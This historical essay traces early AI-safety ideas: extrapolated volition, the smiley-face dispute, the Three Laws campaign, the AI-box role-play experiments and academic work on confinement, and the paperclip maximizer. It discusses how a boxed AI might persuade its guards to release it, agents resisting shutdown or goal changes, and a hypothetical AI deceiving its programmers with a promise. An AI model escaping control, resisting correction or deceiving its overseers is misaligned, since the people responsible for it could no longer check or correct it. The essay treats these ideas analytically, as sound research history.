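*Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness so that the machine had to study human minds and work out a form of altruism based on what people share. Yudkowsky (2004) revised that part of the theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The paper starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition", and proposes that an AI should work out the volition of humankind as a whole. Roko used this version of the theory in his 2010 post about a punishing AI.

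Extrapolating a volition means estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The estimate should also account for how they would influence one another as they matured together. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI should conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

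"Coherent" refers to agreement between people, but the AI also weighs how strong and clear their preferences are. A weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

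Yudkowsky warned against treating coherent extrapolated volition as a plan for building safe AI, though people often discuss it that way. He said that deciding what the machine should do was the easiest part of the problem to explain and "fun" to argue about, which made it a distraction. The hard part was giving a self-modifying machine any fixed aim that would not lead it to wipe out humanity. He also expected his paper on the idea to be out of date within weeks, and he later added a note that this had taken two days.

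### Hibbard's happy machines

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made a more direct proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), arguing that machines should love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

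In May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of the institute's guidelines to the SL4 mailing list. He complained that they left words such as "good" and "valid" undefined, so a rich company or a government could interpret them to suit its own interests, and he called for public regulation of AI. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could enforce Friendliness on unwilling builders, and that the danger was people destroying the world by accident. According to Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, one defender of the institute argued that its guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. Yudkowsky had dismissed that objection in 1997, and this defender on his list still held something like his old premise.

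At the end of the month, Yudkowsky turned to Hibbard's own proposal. He wrote that euphoria drugs would satisfy a machine that valued visible signs of happiness, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work, he argued, as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would not stop at valuing the signs. He compared it to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, but comes to value her in much richer ways as it learns about the world. Hibbard said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

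The mannequins became smiley faces in later versions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* mentions, without naming Hibbard, an AI trained to make humans smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In a 2006 draft of a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky named Hibbard and asked whether his AI would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". That image is easier to remember but further from Hibbard's proposal, because a smiley face lacks the voice and body language that a mannequin could have. Yudkowsky said he had singled out Hibbard because the idea had appeared in a peer-reviewed AI journal. It had actually appeared in a column in *Computer Graphics*, which opens with a note that it is not about the column's usual subject, visualization.

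Hibbard objected that the example was absurd, because a machine clever enough to take over the world could surely tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but said that telling two things apart is different from sorting them into the categories people intended. He illustrated this with the story of an army neural network whose makers wanted it to find camouflaged tanks. It learned to separate cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because either rule gave the right answers on the training photographs.

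He made the same point with an invented list. An AI learns from three human smiles, marked as good examples, and twelve other items (dogs, cats, boats and cars), marked as bad. Later it meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. People want it to accept only the two human smiles, but a rule that also accepts the smiley faces fits the training data just as well. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the new items into good and bad, and nothing in the items shows which way is correct. The AI sorts them by the rule it learned earlier, and more computing power would not replace a wrong rule with the intended one.

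Hibbard answered by proposing to reward the machine for agreeing with the human consensus, since people clearly agree that a smiley face is not a human. By then he had replaced hard-wired recognition with recognition that the machine would learn continually. Yudkowsky replied that the new design had the same problem, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general way of describing how a system learns from reward, with one type of neural network.

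Hibbard was right that he had never proposed that kind of network. But his confidence that the machine would learn the intended category depended on algorithms that he said nobody yet knew. His argument also didn't address the possibility that a machine could know exactly what people mean by happiness but acquire some other goal in training, in which case its knowledge wouldn't protect people. Yudkowsky recognized the mistake because he had made it himself for some years. In 2001 he replied to sceptics who imagined an AI turning the solar system into computers to solve a mathematical problem. He wrote that everyone could see this was unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement might avoid it without any compromise in its design.

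In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) called the smiley-face argument "moot" but conceded a different flaw, that his AI would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. This flaw is close to the first half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection, which concerned euphoria drugs. Hibbard credited the general problem to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. Later readers usually start with the smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a critic's essay, dates the dispute from 2006, three years after the mannequins and the drugs appeared on SL4.

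### The campaign against the Three Laws

Hibbard and the institute did agree that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would not work. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The institute planned a campaign around the film *I, Robot*, which 20th Century Fox was due to release on 16 July 2004. Its call for volunteers that May, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), noted that Asimov had often explored the laws' failures himself and said that the campaign would continue his work of "deconstructing" them.

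*Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), a press release, came out the day before the film *I, Robot*. It announced a website with articles, weekly polls and a reading list. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI. The release did not mention that Asimov had written about the laws' failures, so readers could think the institute was correcting him. The text spread almost unedited. On the day the film opened, Boing Boing (2004) printed Emerson's own words, and a user named tyleremerson submitted nearly the same text to the technology site Slashdot, which ran it above a film review in *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*.

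Two weeks later, Salon's *Mean machines* (2004) made a case against Asimov's laws of robotics without mentioning the institute. A robot in the Arctic might decide that it must carry food to Africa, because staying put would let a child starve. A robot guarding a terrorist who had planted a time bomb would break the First Law whether or not it tortured him. These are problems of ambiguous and conflicting rules, much like the problems in his stories. The institute worried more about a machine that pursues a goal without any conflict, but not the goal its designers thought they had given it.

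### From "friendly" to "aligned"

The studio's advertising for *I, Robot* included a website for a household robot that could wash up and manage its owner's finances. Next to a product like that, "Friendly AI" sounds as if it means a polite machine. Yudkowsky had written his definition to exclude that reading, but few people who heard the phrase would have read a technical book to learn what the capital F meant. Even careful summaries could change the meaning. The 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, describing a later chapter by Yudkowsky, explains friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans". This describes a feeling instead of behaviour and omits the requirement that the machine do people good.

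The plainest version of the idea spread most easily. In 2016 Yudkowsky sent the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about AI risk, a list of claims that included "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed with the first but found the others too full of jargon to judge, and wrongly assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. If moral internalism is false, that is a reason to expect that a clever machine might not be nice, and Yudkowsky took years to accept that it is false.

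By then he was using other names for the problem. His contribution to a 2015 collection on thinking machines was titled *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015), and "alignment" soon became the standard term. Unlike "Friendly", it doesn't suggest good manners, but it also sets a weaker requirement. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend or value, and those people might be a single company or government. Many researchers could still call an AI aligned if it served its owners faithfully and harmed everyone else, but it would not be Friendly in the 2001 sense.

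## The AI-box experiments

When Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a superintelligence would need the right goals, he assumed that nobody could restrain one by force. People often objected that an AI is software on a computer, so its makers could leave out the network connection and the robot arms, and let it only exchange text with them until they were sure it was safe. Members of the lists called this arrangement an AI box. If it worked, the makers could switch the machine on before solving the problem of its goals.

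Yudkowsky usually answered that the person guarding the box would open it. In 2002 he tried to demonstrate this by playing the AI in private text chats with people who said nothing could persuade them. He won both games that year, then played three more and won one. The players have never published the conversations.

### Confinement before the experiments

The idea of boxing is older than SL4. Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity attributes it to Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had made nanotechnology famous. According to Vinge, Drexler expected superhuman machines and agreed they would be a threat, but thought people could confine them and then examine and use their results safely.

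Vinge considered confinement impractical in principle. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's time lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could come up with advice that would help the masters and incidentally set the prisoner free.

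This argument relies on the machine's speed, and the masters in it never decide to let anyone out. Yudkowsky made the less plausible-sounding claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could make its guard want to release it just by typing.

### The two games of 2002

Yudkowsky (2002) announced the games to the Extropians list on 6 July 2002 in *AI-Box Experiments*, which opens with a dialogue he assumed readers would find familiar. One person suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its original programmers. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than humans, but that a "transhuman" one, which thinks faster and better than any human, could "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first person can't imagine anything even such a mind could say to change a firm decision, and points out that one can always say no. The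 second then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay $10 if the first person, as gatekeeper, has not let the AI out.

Yudkowsky had already played this game twice. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both men let the AI out, although McFadzean knew that Russell had done so and said this proved nothing about what he himself would do. The second game took about four hours. Yudkowsky explained on the list that the gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, after which the AI could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to stay.

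The players had agreed on almost no rules beforehand except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future ones and put it on a web page, where he said that he had voluntarily kept to the AI's side of it in both games. Its main rules are:

- The AI player may offer or threaten anything within the story but nothing in real life. The payment for failing is the only real money involved.
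- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A trick that gets the gatekeeper to type the right words doesn't count, and neither does a gift that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must pay attention for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal or dropping out of character.
- The gatekeeper alone decides, without a committee and without consulting friends.
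- The AI player decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper performs on the AI in the story, while the gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The rule about gifts makes the AI player's task harder than a real AI's would be, since a real AI would not need anyone's informed consent. The rule about committees makes the task easier, because the AI player has to persuade only one person.

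List members began criticizing the design within a day. Michael Wiik called it ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied, beginning with the promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that lying would not help, because the gatekeeper had to send the message announcing the release. Colin Hales doubted that an AI able to understand its jailer that well would be in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory. He thought none of them would matter if he could show that the humans would open the door.

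Anders Sandberg suggested a role-playing version, with a committee of gatekeepers and a story that gave them reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky wanted to hear the results but asked him to label them as role-playing. He wrote that both sides should have a fair chance in a role-playing game, but that it "would have been a fair answer" if the experiment had shown that the AI's side had no chance.

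This made the experiment sound more even-handed than it was. A win by a human playing the AI is some evidence that a far more capable mind could win too, but even many losses would be little evidence of what such a mind could do. The games could therefore support Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligence but not refute it.

### Three more games

Yudkowsky disclosed the other three games in 2008, near the end of an essay on attempting things that seem impossible. People had started offering him thousands of dollars to play, and he quoted one offer of $5,000. He admitted that they did not seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them. They were curious, and the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played three of them.

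| Game | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Did the gatekeeper release the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he fails | Yes |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he fails | Yes |
| Disclosed 2008 | Not named | Larger, exact sum not given | Yes |
| Disclosed 2008 | Not named | Larger, exact sum not given | No |
| Disclosed 2008 | Not named | Larger, exact sum not given | No |

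Yudkowsky stopped after the second defeat because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. The effort and the losing had ruined that day and the next for him.

The $5,000 offer he quoted also reversed the direction of the payment. In 2002 a gatekeeper who released the AI only gave up a small prize, but under this offer he would have had to pay. The gatekeeper who released the AI in this later round told LessWrong readers afterwards that he had meant to ignore the stakes because he wanted to see the methods. He thought that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone who had a real reason outside the game to win, and that the easy victory had made Yudkowsky overconfident about the other two gatekeepers.

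### How much five games can show

If every gatekeeper had the same chance of releasing the AI and the games were independent, three releases in five games would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 95 percent for that chance. If the true chance were 15 percent, three or more releases in five games would occur only about once in forty tries, as would three or fewer if it were 95 percent. The two games publicly known before 2008, which both ended in release, give an interval of about 16 to 100 percent. The AI's two losses barely change the lower end, so the evidence that release is possible is about as strong as before, but they show that the AI does not always win.

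Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the gatekeepers were not a random sample of any population. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing, but he dropped it for the three later games. Those games had higher stakes and less sincere gatekeepers, so nobody can tell which change caused his two losses, or whether he was just unlucky.

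Yudkowsky could reply that he never needed a success rate, because one clear counterexample was enough to refute a claim as strong as his opponents'. They reasoned that because they could not think of anything that would persuade them, nothing would. Yudkowsky argued that a person who can't think of a persuasive argument just hasn't found one yet. Russell and McFadzean had both been confident that they could not be persuaded, and both turned out to be wrong within a few hours.

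It is less certain that the games were clear counterexamples. On 8 July Finney wrote that he would never have believed two hours of conversation could change the mind of someone with a firm commitment, but he wondered how firm the commitment had been. The gatekeepers had said they were determined, yet nobody knew why they wanted to keep the AI in the box or what they imagined would happen if they gave in. A gatekeeper who sees the game as an interesting way to spend an evening has little to lose by letting the AI out.

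Others have argued about whether larger bets would fix this. A real gatekeeper would presumably have a great deal at stake, so a game for $10 looks too easy for the AI. One LessWrong reader argued the opposite, that money gives gatekeepers a reason to refuse even when they have come to believe that releasing the AI would be right within the story. A game without stakes might therefore be closer to reality, if the gatekeeper can really enter into it. Both objections seem sound. Real life would also be harder on the gatekeeper in some ways, since they would have to hold out for years against something much more intelligent than Yudkowsky.

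Timwi (2011) raised a different problem on LessWrong in *About the AI-Box experiment*. He argued that a gatekeeper who gives in has only posted a message saying so, which is much less serious than releasing a dangerous machine, and that the AI player is a real person who might pressure the gatekeeper in real life. Another member replied that the rules forbade such pressure. Timwi answered that he could not know what had happened in the chat without seeing it. The member's reply was further weakened because Yudkowsky wrote that rule only after the first two games, and readers have only his word that he followed it in them.

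The games also tested only one way of guarding an AI. Arenamontanus, a name Sandberg uses online, passed on a colleague's counterexample in Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on a role-playing game forum. Plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release, he wrote, but very few get out that way. Prisons require several people to agree, punish disloyal jailers, and have others check the jailers' decisions. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of an AI's links to the outside world to people who never talk to it. Arenamontanus thought such measures could make weak individuals into a stronger group, but doubted that anyone could prove them secure against a superintelligence.

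### The argument over secrecy

When a member of the Extropians list asked to read the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He did not want people to read a transcript and say that they would not have fallen for that. He thought they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeepers. He added, apparently as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer). The protocol gives another reason for secrecy, which is that it protects both players from embarrassment when one may use any kind of argument and the other may be stubborn in any way.

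The first reason is better than it sounds. An argument that persuades someone after hours of conversation may look weak to a person who only reads it, and that reader would learn little about whether the same conversation would have persuaded them. A published transcript could easily have made boxing's supporters more confident without good grounds.

But secrecy also hides any faults in the experiment. Commenting on Yudkowsky's account, Ron Garret wrote that keeping experimental data secret is "anathema to science". He pointed out that readers could not rule out a hoax, since the only evidence of a win was the gatekeeper's statement. When a commenter who said he had taken part assured readers that there had been no cheap tricks, Garret asked how anyone could know that he was telling the truth, or even existed. In the discussion of Timwi's post, the user XiXiDu complained of having to take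 Yudkowsky's word for too many things, including this. Another user replied that a transcript could also be faked.

A hoax seems unlikely, because several people would have had to keep it up for years, and someone inventing results would have little reason to include two humiliating defeats. The more serious problem is that nobody can tell from the public record what the wins depended on. If an argument worked only because the gatekeeper belonged to the same small community, it would be no threat to a trained guard from outside it. If it would work on almost anybody, that would be very alarming, and designers of real safeguards would need to know about it.

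Finney made a proposal in 2002 that would have avoided much of this. Before the game, other people would publicly ask the gatekeeper why the AI had to stay in the box and suggest further reasons to keep it there. The game itself could stay secret. Readers could then judge how committed the gatekeeper had been, and a change of mind would be far more impressive. Yudkowsky found the idea very interesting, promised to suggest it next time, and added it to his web page. He may have suggested it, but no such conversation has ever appeared. He had also recommended that players announce each game publicly in advance, but he did not publicly mention his own last three until 2008.

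That year he invited readers to arrange games among themselves and asked them to announce the bets beforehand, so that everyone would have some idea of the statistics. Otherwise, players might report their wins but not their losses. Garret signed up to play the AI. He started by assuming that success required secrecy, and said this led him to an approach he could not reveal even if it worked. He lost, but thought he had put up a good fight.

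### From anecdote to "experimental evidence"

On the web page with the protocol, Yudkowsky warned that the AI box's results were "strictly anecdotal evidence", although he sometimes called it an "experiment" or a "simulation". He wrote that whether such evidence is better than none was "between you and your philosophy of science". He had made a stronger claim on the mailing list in July 2002. When Wiik asked what the experiment would prove, Yudkowsky replied, "What it proves is this", and said its point was to show that people who trusted themselves to keep the AI in were wrong.

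The next year, Bostrom published *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper better known for its paperclip example. He wrote that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to act only by exchanging text, "might be able to break out" by persuading the people in charge to release it. He added that there was "even some preliminary experimental evidence that this would be the case" and cited Yudkowsky's page in a note.

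This small change in wording makes the evidence sound much stronger. Calling it "anecdotal" warns readers not to rely on it, whereas "preliminary experimental" suggests a research programme that has produced its first findings and will produce more. The sentence also replaces "might" with "would". The paper doesn't mention that the evidence consisted of two private chats, that the person playing the AI had set up both, or that he was trying to prove a point. Bostrom did give the source, so anyone could have checked, but academic readers seldom follow up a passing remark in a six-page paper.

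Yudkowsky's warning may not have been on the page when Bostrom cited it, so it would be unfair to say that Bostrom ignored it. The page has a 2002 copyright notice, but it must have changed after its announcement on 6 July, since it includes the suggestion that Finney made two days later. It also mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that dates from 2013. The present copy therefore can't establish what the page contained at the time of Bostrom's citation.

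Bostrom's sentence about experimental evidence appears both in the version of the paper that gives the page's original address and in the "slightly revised" version now on his website. The revised version has an updated link to Yudkowsky's page but the same description of what the page reports. A reader who followed the link would not learn about the defeats, because Yudkowsky never added the last three games to his page, which still gives the number of tests so far as two.

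### How the defeats dropped out

By 2008 users of Something Awful, a large humour forum, had discovered the story. They could not understand why anyone would give up $10 when they could just keep typing "no". One user called Yudkowsky the scariest person they had ever come across on the internet, and another thought that either the tests were fake or he was "some kind of evil genius". These posters knew of only two games, both of which Yudkowsky had won, because he had not yet told anyone about the others.

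Around the same time, members of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, noticed that Yudkowsky was a reader and voted a thread of questions for him onto its front page. He felt obliged to give them something, so he told them there was no especially clever trick and he had won "the hard way". The hint made his wins seem less mysterious, but it was all he had revealed about his methods, so people repeated it and speculated about what it meant.

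In the 2008 essay that disclosed his defeats, Yudkowsky also reprinted the Something Awful comments with evident pleasure. The essay was about the will to attempt the impossible, and its main example was his two early wins. The defeats came many paragraphs later, as a warning that even a desperate effort can fail. Someone who read only the first part, or only the protocol page, would have thought he had won every time.

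Many later retellings give that perfect record. Byzantine Laser told fellow players that the researcher had freed the AI in the first two trials, and did not mention any others. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, a post on another forum, listed what "both" experiments had in common, including that the gatekeeper let the AI out. The story also reached the webcomic xkcd. Sceptics reported the record more accurately, perhaps because the losses supported their case. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, reports five games and two losses in its article *AI-box experiment*.

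Retellings have also changed the rules. *The Singularity* (2014), an article in the student newspaper *The Manitoban*, describes Yudkowsky's games with Russell and McFadzean and then says that there were "only a few rules to the trial", including a ban on offering the gatekeeper real money. Yudkowsky wrote down that ban after both games were over. The article gives the impression that the 2002 games followed a fixed protocol, but the protocol was Yudkowsky's advice for future games, based on what he remembered of those two.

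### What academics made of boxing

Philosophers and computer scientists took up boxing about eight years after the first games. The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke about it at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to a blog report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he thought simulated evolution was the most promising route to machines far beyond human intelligence, and also the safest, because people could run it inside a virtual world and control its effects. He called this the "leakproof singularity". One of his rules was "no red pills", a reference to the pill in the film *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is a simulation.

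Chalmers (2010) was more pessimistic when he wrote the argument up in *The Singularity*, which noted that discussion of the subject had so far taken place largely in "nonacademic circles, including Internet forums". He still thought it sensible to start AI systems in virtual worlds and watch their behavior before giving them access to ours. But he argued that if nothing can leak out of such a world, nobody can observe the AI, and there is no reason to build it. If people do observe it, the AI affects them, and through them everything else. Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof singularity was impossible or at least pointless, and he expected that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

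A box becomes more useful but less safe as more information passes through it, so boxing is hard even for careful guards. Chalmers therefore thought isolation would help most with early systems, while they were still weak enough for people to study. The argument about this tradeoff doesn't depend on evidence from chat games.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", a boxed machine that does nothing except answer questions. Sandberg had proposed the committee version of the experiments in 2002, and Bostrom had supplied the phrase about experimental evidence. The three treated physical isolation as one of several methods of control, alongside rules for the people who ask the questions and attempts to shape the machine's motives, and found weaknesses in all of them. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted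 AI but could still be dangerous.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated the question as a computer security problem. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), a response to Chalmers, he borrowed the term "confinement problem" from 1970s research on preventing programs from leaking the data they handle. His proposed security protocol restricts what the guards may ask and what kinds of answer they may receive, so that much less depends on their willpower. He claimed only that such a protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it.

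Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) complained in *Safety Engineering for AGI* that most papers on machine ethics, the main academic alternative to boxing, only argued about which human school of ethics to put into machines, and considered machines of roughly human intelligence or below. Boxing at least dealt with more powerful machines. These papers on boxing also treated it as an extra precaution, which is a narrower and more useful idea than the one Yudkowsky attacked in 2002. His opponents had wanted to keep an AI in the box until it convinced them that it was safe, so its release would have depended on how persuasive it was. The five chat games are no argument against using a box as an extra precaution, because that use doesn't require the box to be sufficient.

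Some LessWrong members came to prefer a different objection to boxing, one that does not depend on the AI persuading anyone. If one group can build and box a superintelligence, other groups will soon be able to build one too, and eventually somebody will decide that theirs is loyal enough to release. Developers now routinely give less capable AI agents live internet connections. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four break-ins in which Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems during security tests. They could do this because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and they did not have to persuade a gatekeeper.

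## The paperclip maximizer and its changing lesson

The standard example of an AI with the wrong goal, on the mailing lists and later almost everywhere else, is the paperclip maximizer. This imagined superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses up the Earth and its inhabitants in the process. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote about such a machine in 2003. Neither text includes an order to the machine, although most people who know the example today learned it as a story about an AI that takes a careless order literally.

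### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is a passing remark by Yudkowsky on 11 March 2003, in an argument on the Extropians list about hostile AIs. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected such machines to have any of the qualities under discussion, but he expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us, but that we need our whole moral make-up to see it that way. He did not explain how a machine might acquire the goal or what it would do to the rest of the world.

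The paperclip example appears twice in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the short conference paper that also cited the AI-box games. In a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a sole goal that was "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change this goal. Just before that, he described an equally possible machine that wants only to serve humanity and has no desire to rebel. He used the paperclips here only to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and did not attribute the machine's goal to anyone's mistake.

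The machine appears again three pages later, in a discussion of risks. This time "a well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not say what the mistake was or what the programmers had wanted, whether paperclips or something else.

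His next sentence describes a subtler failure, a false utopia that looks desirable now but has lost something essential to human life. He then warns people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* quotes the passage but replaces the false utopia with an ellipsis, so the warning about wishes directly follows the paperclips. A reader of the shortened version could easily conclude that somebody had wished for paperclips.

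Bostrom had also given a reason not to worry much about careless wording. He wrote that people would not always have to define a goal in detail, because they could have the superintelligence work out "the real intention of our request". This helps only if the machine's goal is already to do what people intend, which is why he thought the choice of its first top goal was so important.

### Who thought of it first

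In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a podcast transcript, Harris asked whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me," but added, "It could still be Bostrom." He said someone had searched the archives of the mailing list where he thought the idea had started and found that Yudkowsky was the first to write "paperclips" there.

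Yudkowsky recalled that somebody had asked what right people had to constrain minds smarter than their own, since whatever those minds created would surely be worthwhile. He had answered that he was worried about a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning a rule for scoring outcomes that came out more or less by chance. The highest-scoring outcome would happen to be a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip. The surviving message, from March 2003, doesn't include the molecular shape or the random rule. In February 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find the original, which he believed he had sent to the Extropians list or SL4, but nobody seems to have produced it.

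A LessWrong commenter later used an AI model to search both archives. The search found no mention of paperclips before March 2003 and dated the first SL4 discussion to June 2004. But it missed at least one message, an SL4 post archived under February 2004 in which Yudkowsky mentioned "making lots of paperclips". It may have missed earlier messages too, and some lists of the period, such as the restricted one of 1999, never had a public archive.

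According to the same search, Bostrom's conference ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003 in Baden-Baden, and the paper appeared on his website in the days just after. If those dates are right, Yudkowsky's remark is almost five months older than the public paper. Bostrom could still have had the idea first, because authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, and he gives only the year of publication. He belonged to the Extropians list and may have read the message. The two men may also have talked about the example, or thought of it separately. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on other subjects in the paper, but credits nobody for the paperclips.

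The lost message may never have existed. At the end of May 2003, in his dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky described a machine that fills the world with tiny manufactured mannequins. Fifteen years later, he could have merged his memory of that message with one about paperclips from two months earlier. This is a guess, but it would explain why he remembered a single message with details found only in two separate surviving messages.

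### Four premises

Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine as an agent that always chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, it values each paperclip in proportion to the number of seconds the clip lasts, and it values nothing else. The argument that such a machine would end humanity depends on four premises, and a critic can reject any of them.

The first is orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Mailing list members had been using the idea for years before Bostrom (2012) named it in *The superintelligent will*, after the geometry of axes at right angles. Some LessWrong members rejected it. One expected a superintelligence to treat paperclips as a compulsion, which it could put on hold while it developed mining and space-travel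 technology. But a machine would put its goal on hold only if it had another goal that it preferred, and a paperclip maximizer by definition has none.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI works out which actions will earn the most reward, and does so in the same way whatever the reward is for. Nobody could build AIXI, so Armstrong also argued that physically possible agents could have such goals. His argument is a good answer to people who think, as the young Yudkowsky did, that intelligence brings kindness, but it doesn't show that anybody is likely to build a machine with a worthless goal.

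The argument also requires the machine to keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that an agent judges every option by the goals it has at the time. If it wants X, it will not turn itself into something that wants Y when doing so would make X less likely. He meant this as reassurance, since a truly friendly machine would stay friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximizer would also keep its goal.

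People do change their deepest goals. Bostrom accepted that his reasoning might not apply to them, because they have many competing desires and often no clear top goal. He thought it applied to a machine designed with an explicit top goal, and recommended building such machines for that reason. It is less clear that the reasoning applies to a system that learns its behaviour from data and has no written goal to protect.

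Even a pure paperclip maximizer might choose to change its goal. Suppose its programmers can inspect its code and will switch it off unless it cares about them. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It might therefore expect to get more paperclips by rewriting itself to care equally about paperclips and the programmers' wishes.

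Instrumental convergence, the third premise, is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and better methods, and hard to achieve once the machine is switched off. Omohundro thought even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged and try to acquire more computers unless its designers took great care. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless something explicitly counteracted them, a condition that later summaries often omit.

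The idea is older than the paperclip example. Marvin Minsky once suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* uses both examples to show that solving a mathematical problem and making paperclips are goals that could lead to the same behaviour.

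This premise also explains why a machine with no hostility would kill people. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." In a list of claims he sent to Caplan in 2016, he described leaving a person alive as an opportunity cost. Retellings tend to make this more literal. In TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an article from a data-industry training company, the machine turns people's atoms into paperclips. An adult body contains roughly four grams of iron, enough for about four ordinary clips. The much greater danger to people would be that they live on a planet made largely of iron and might try to stop the machine from using it.

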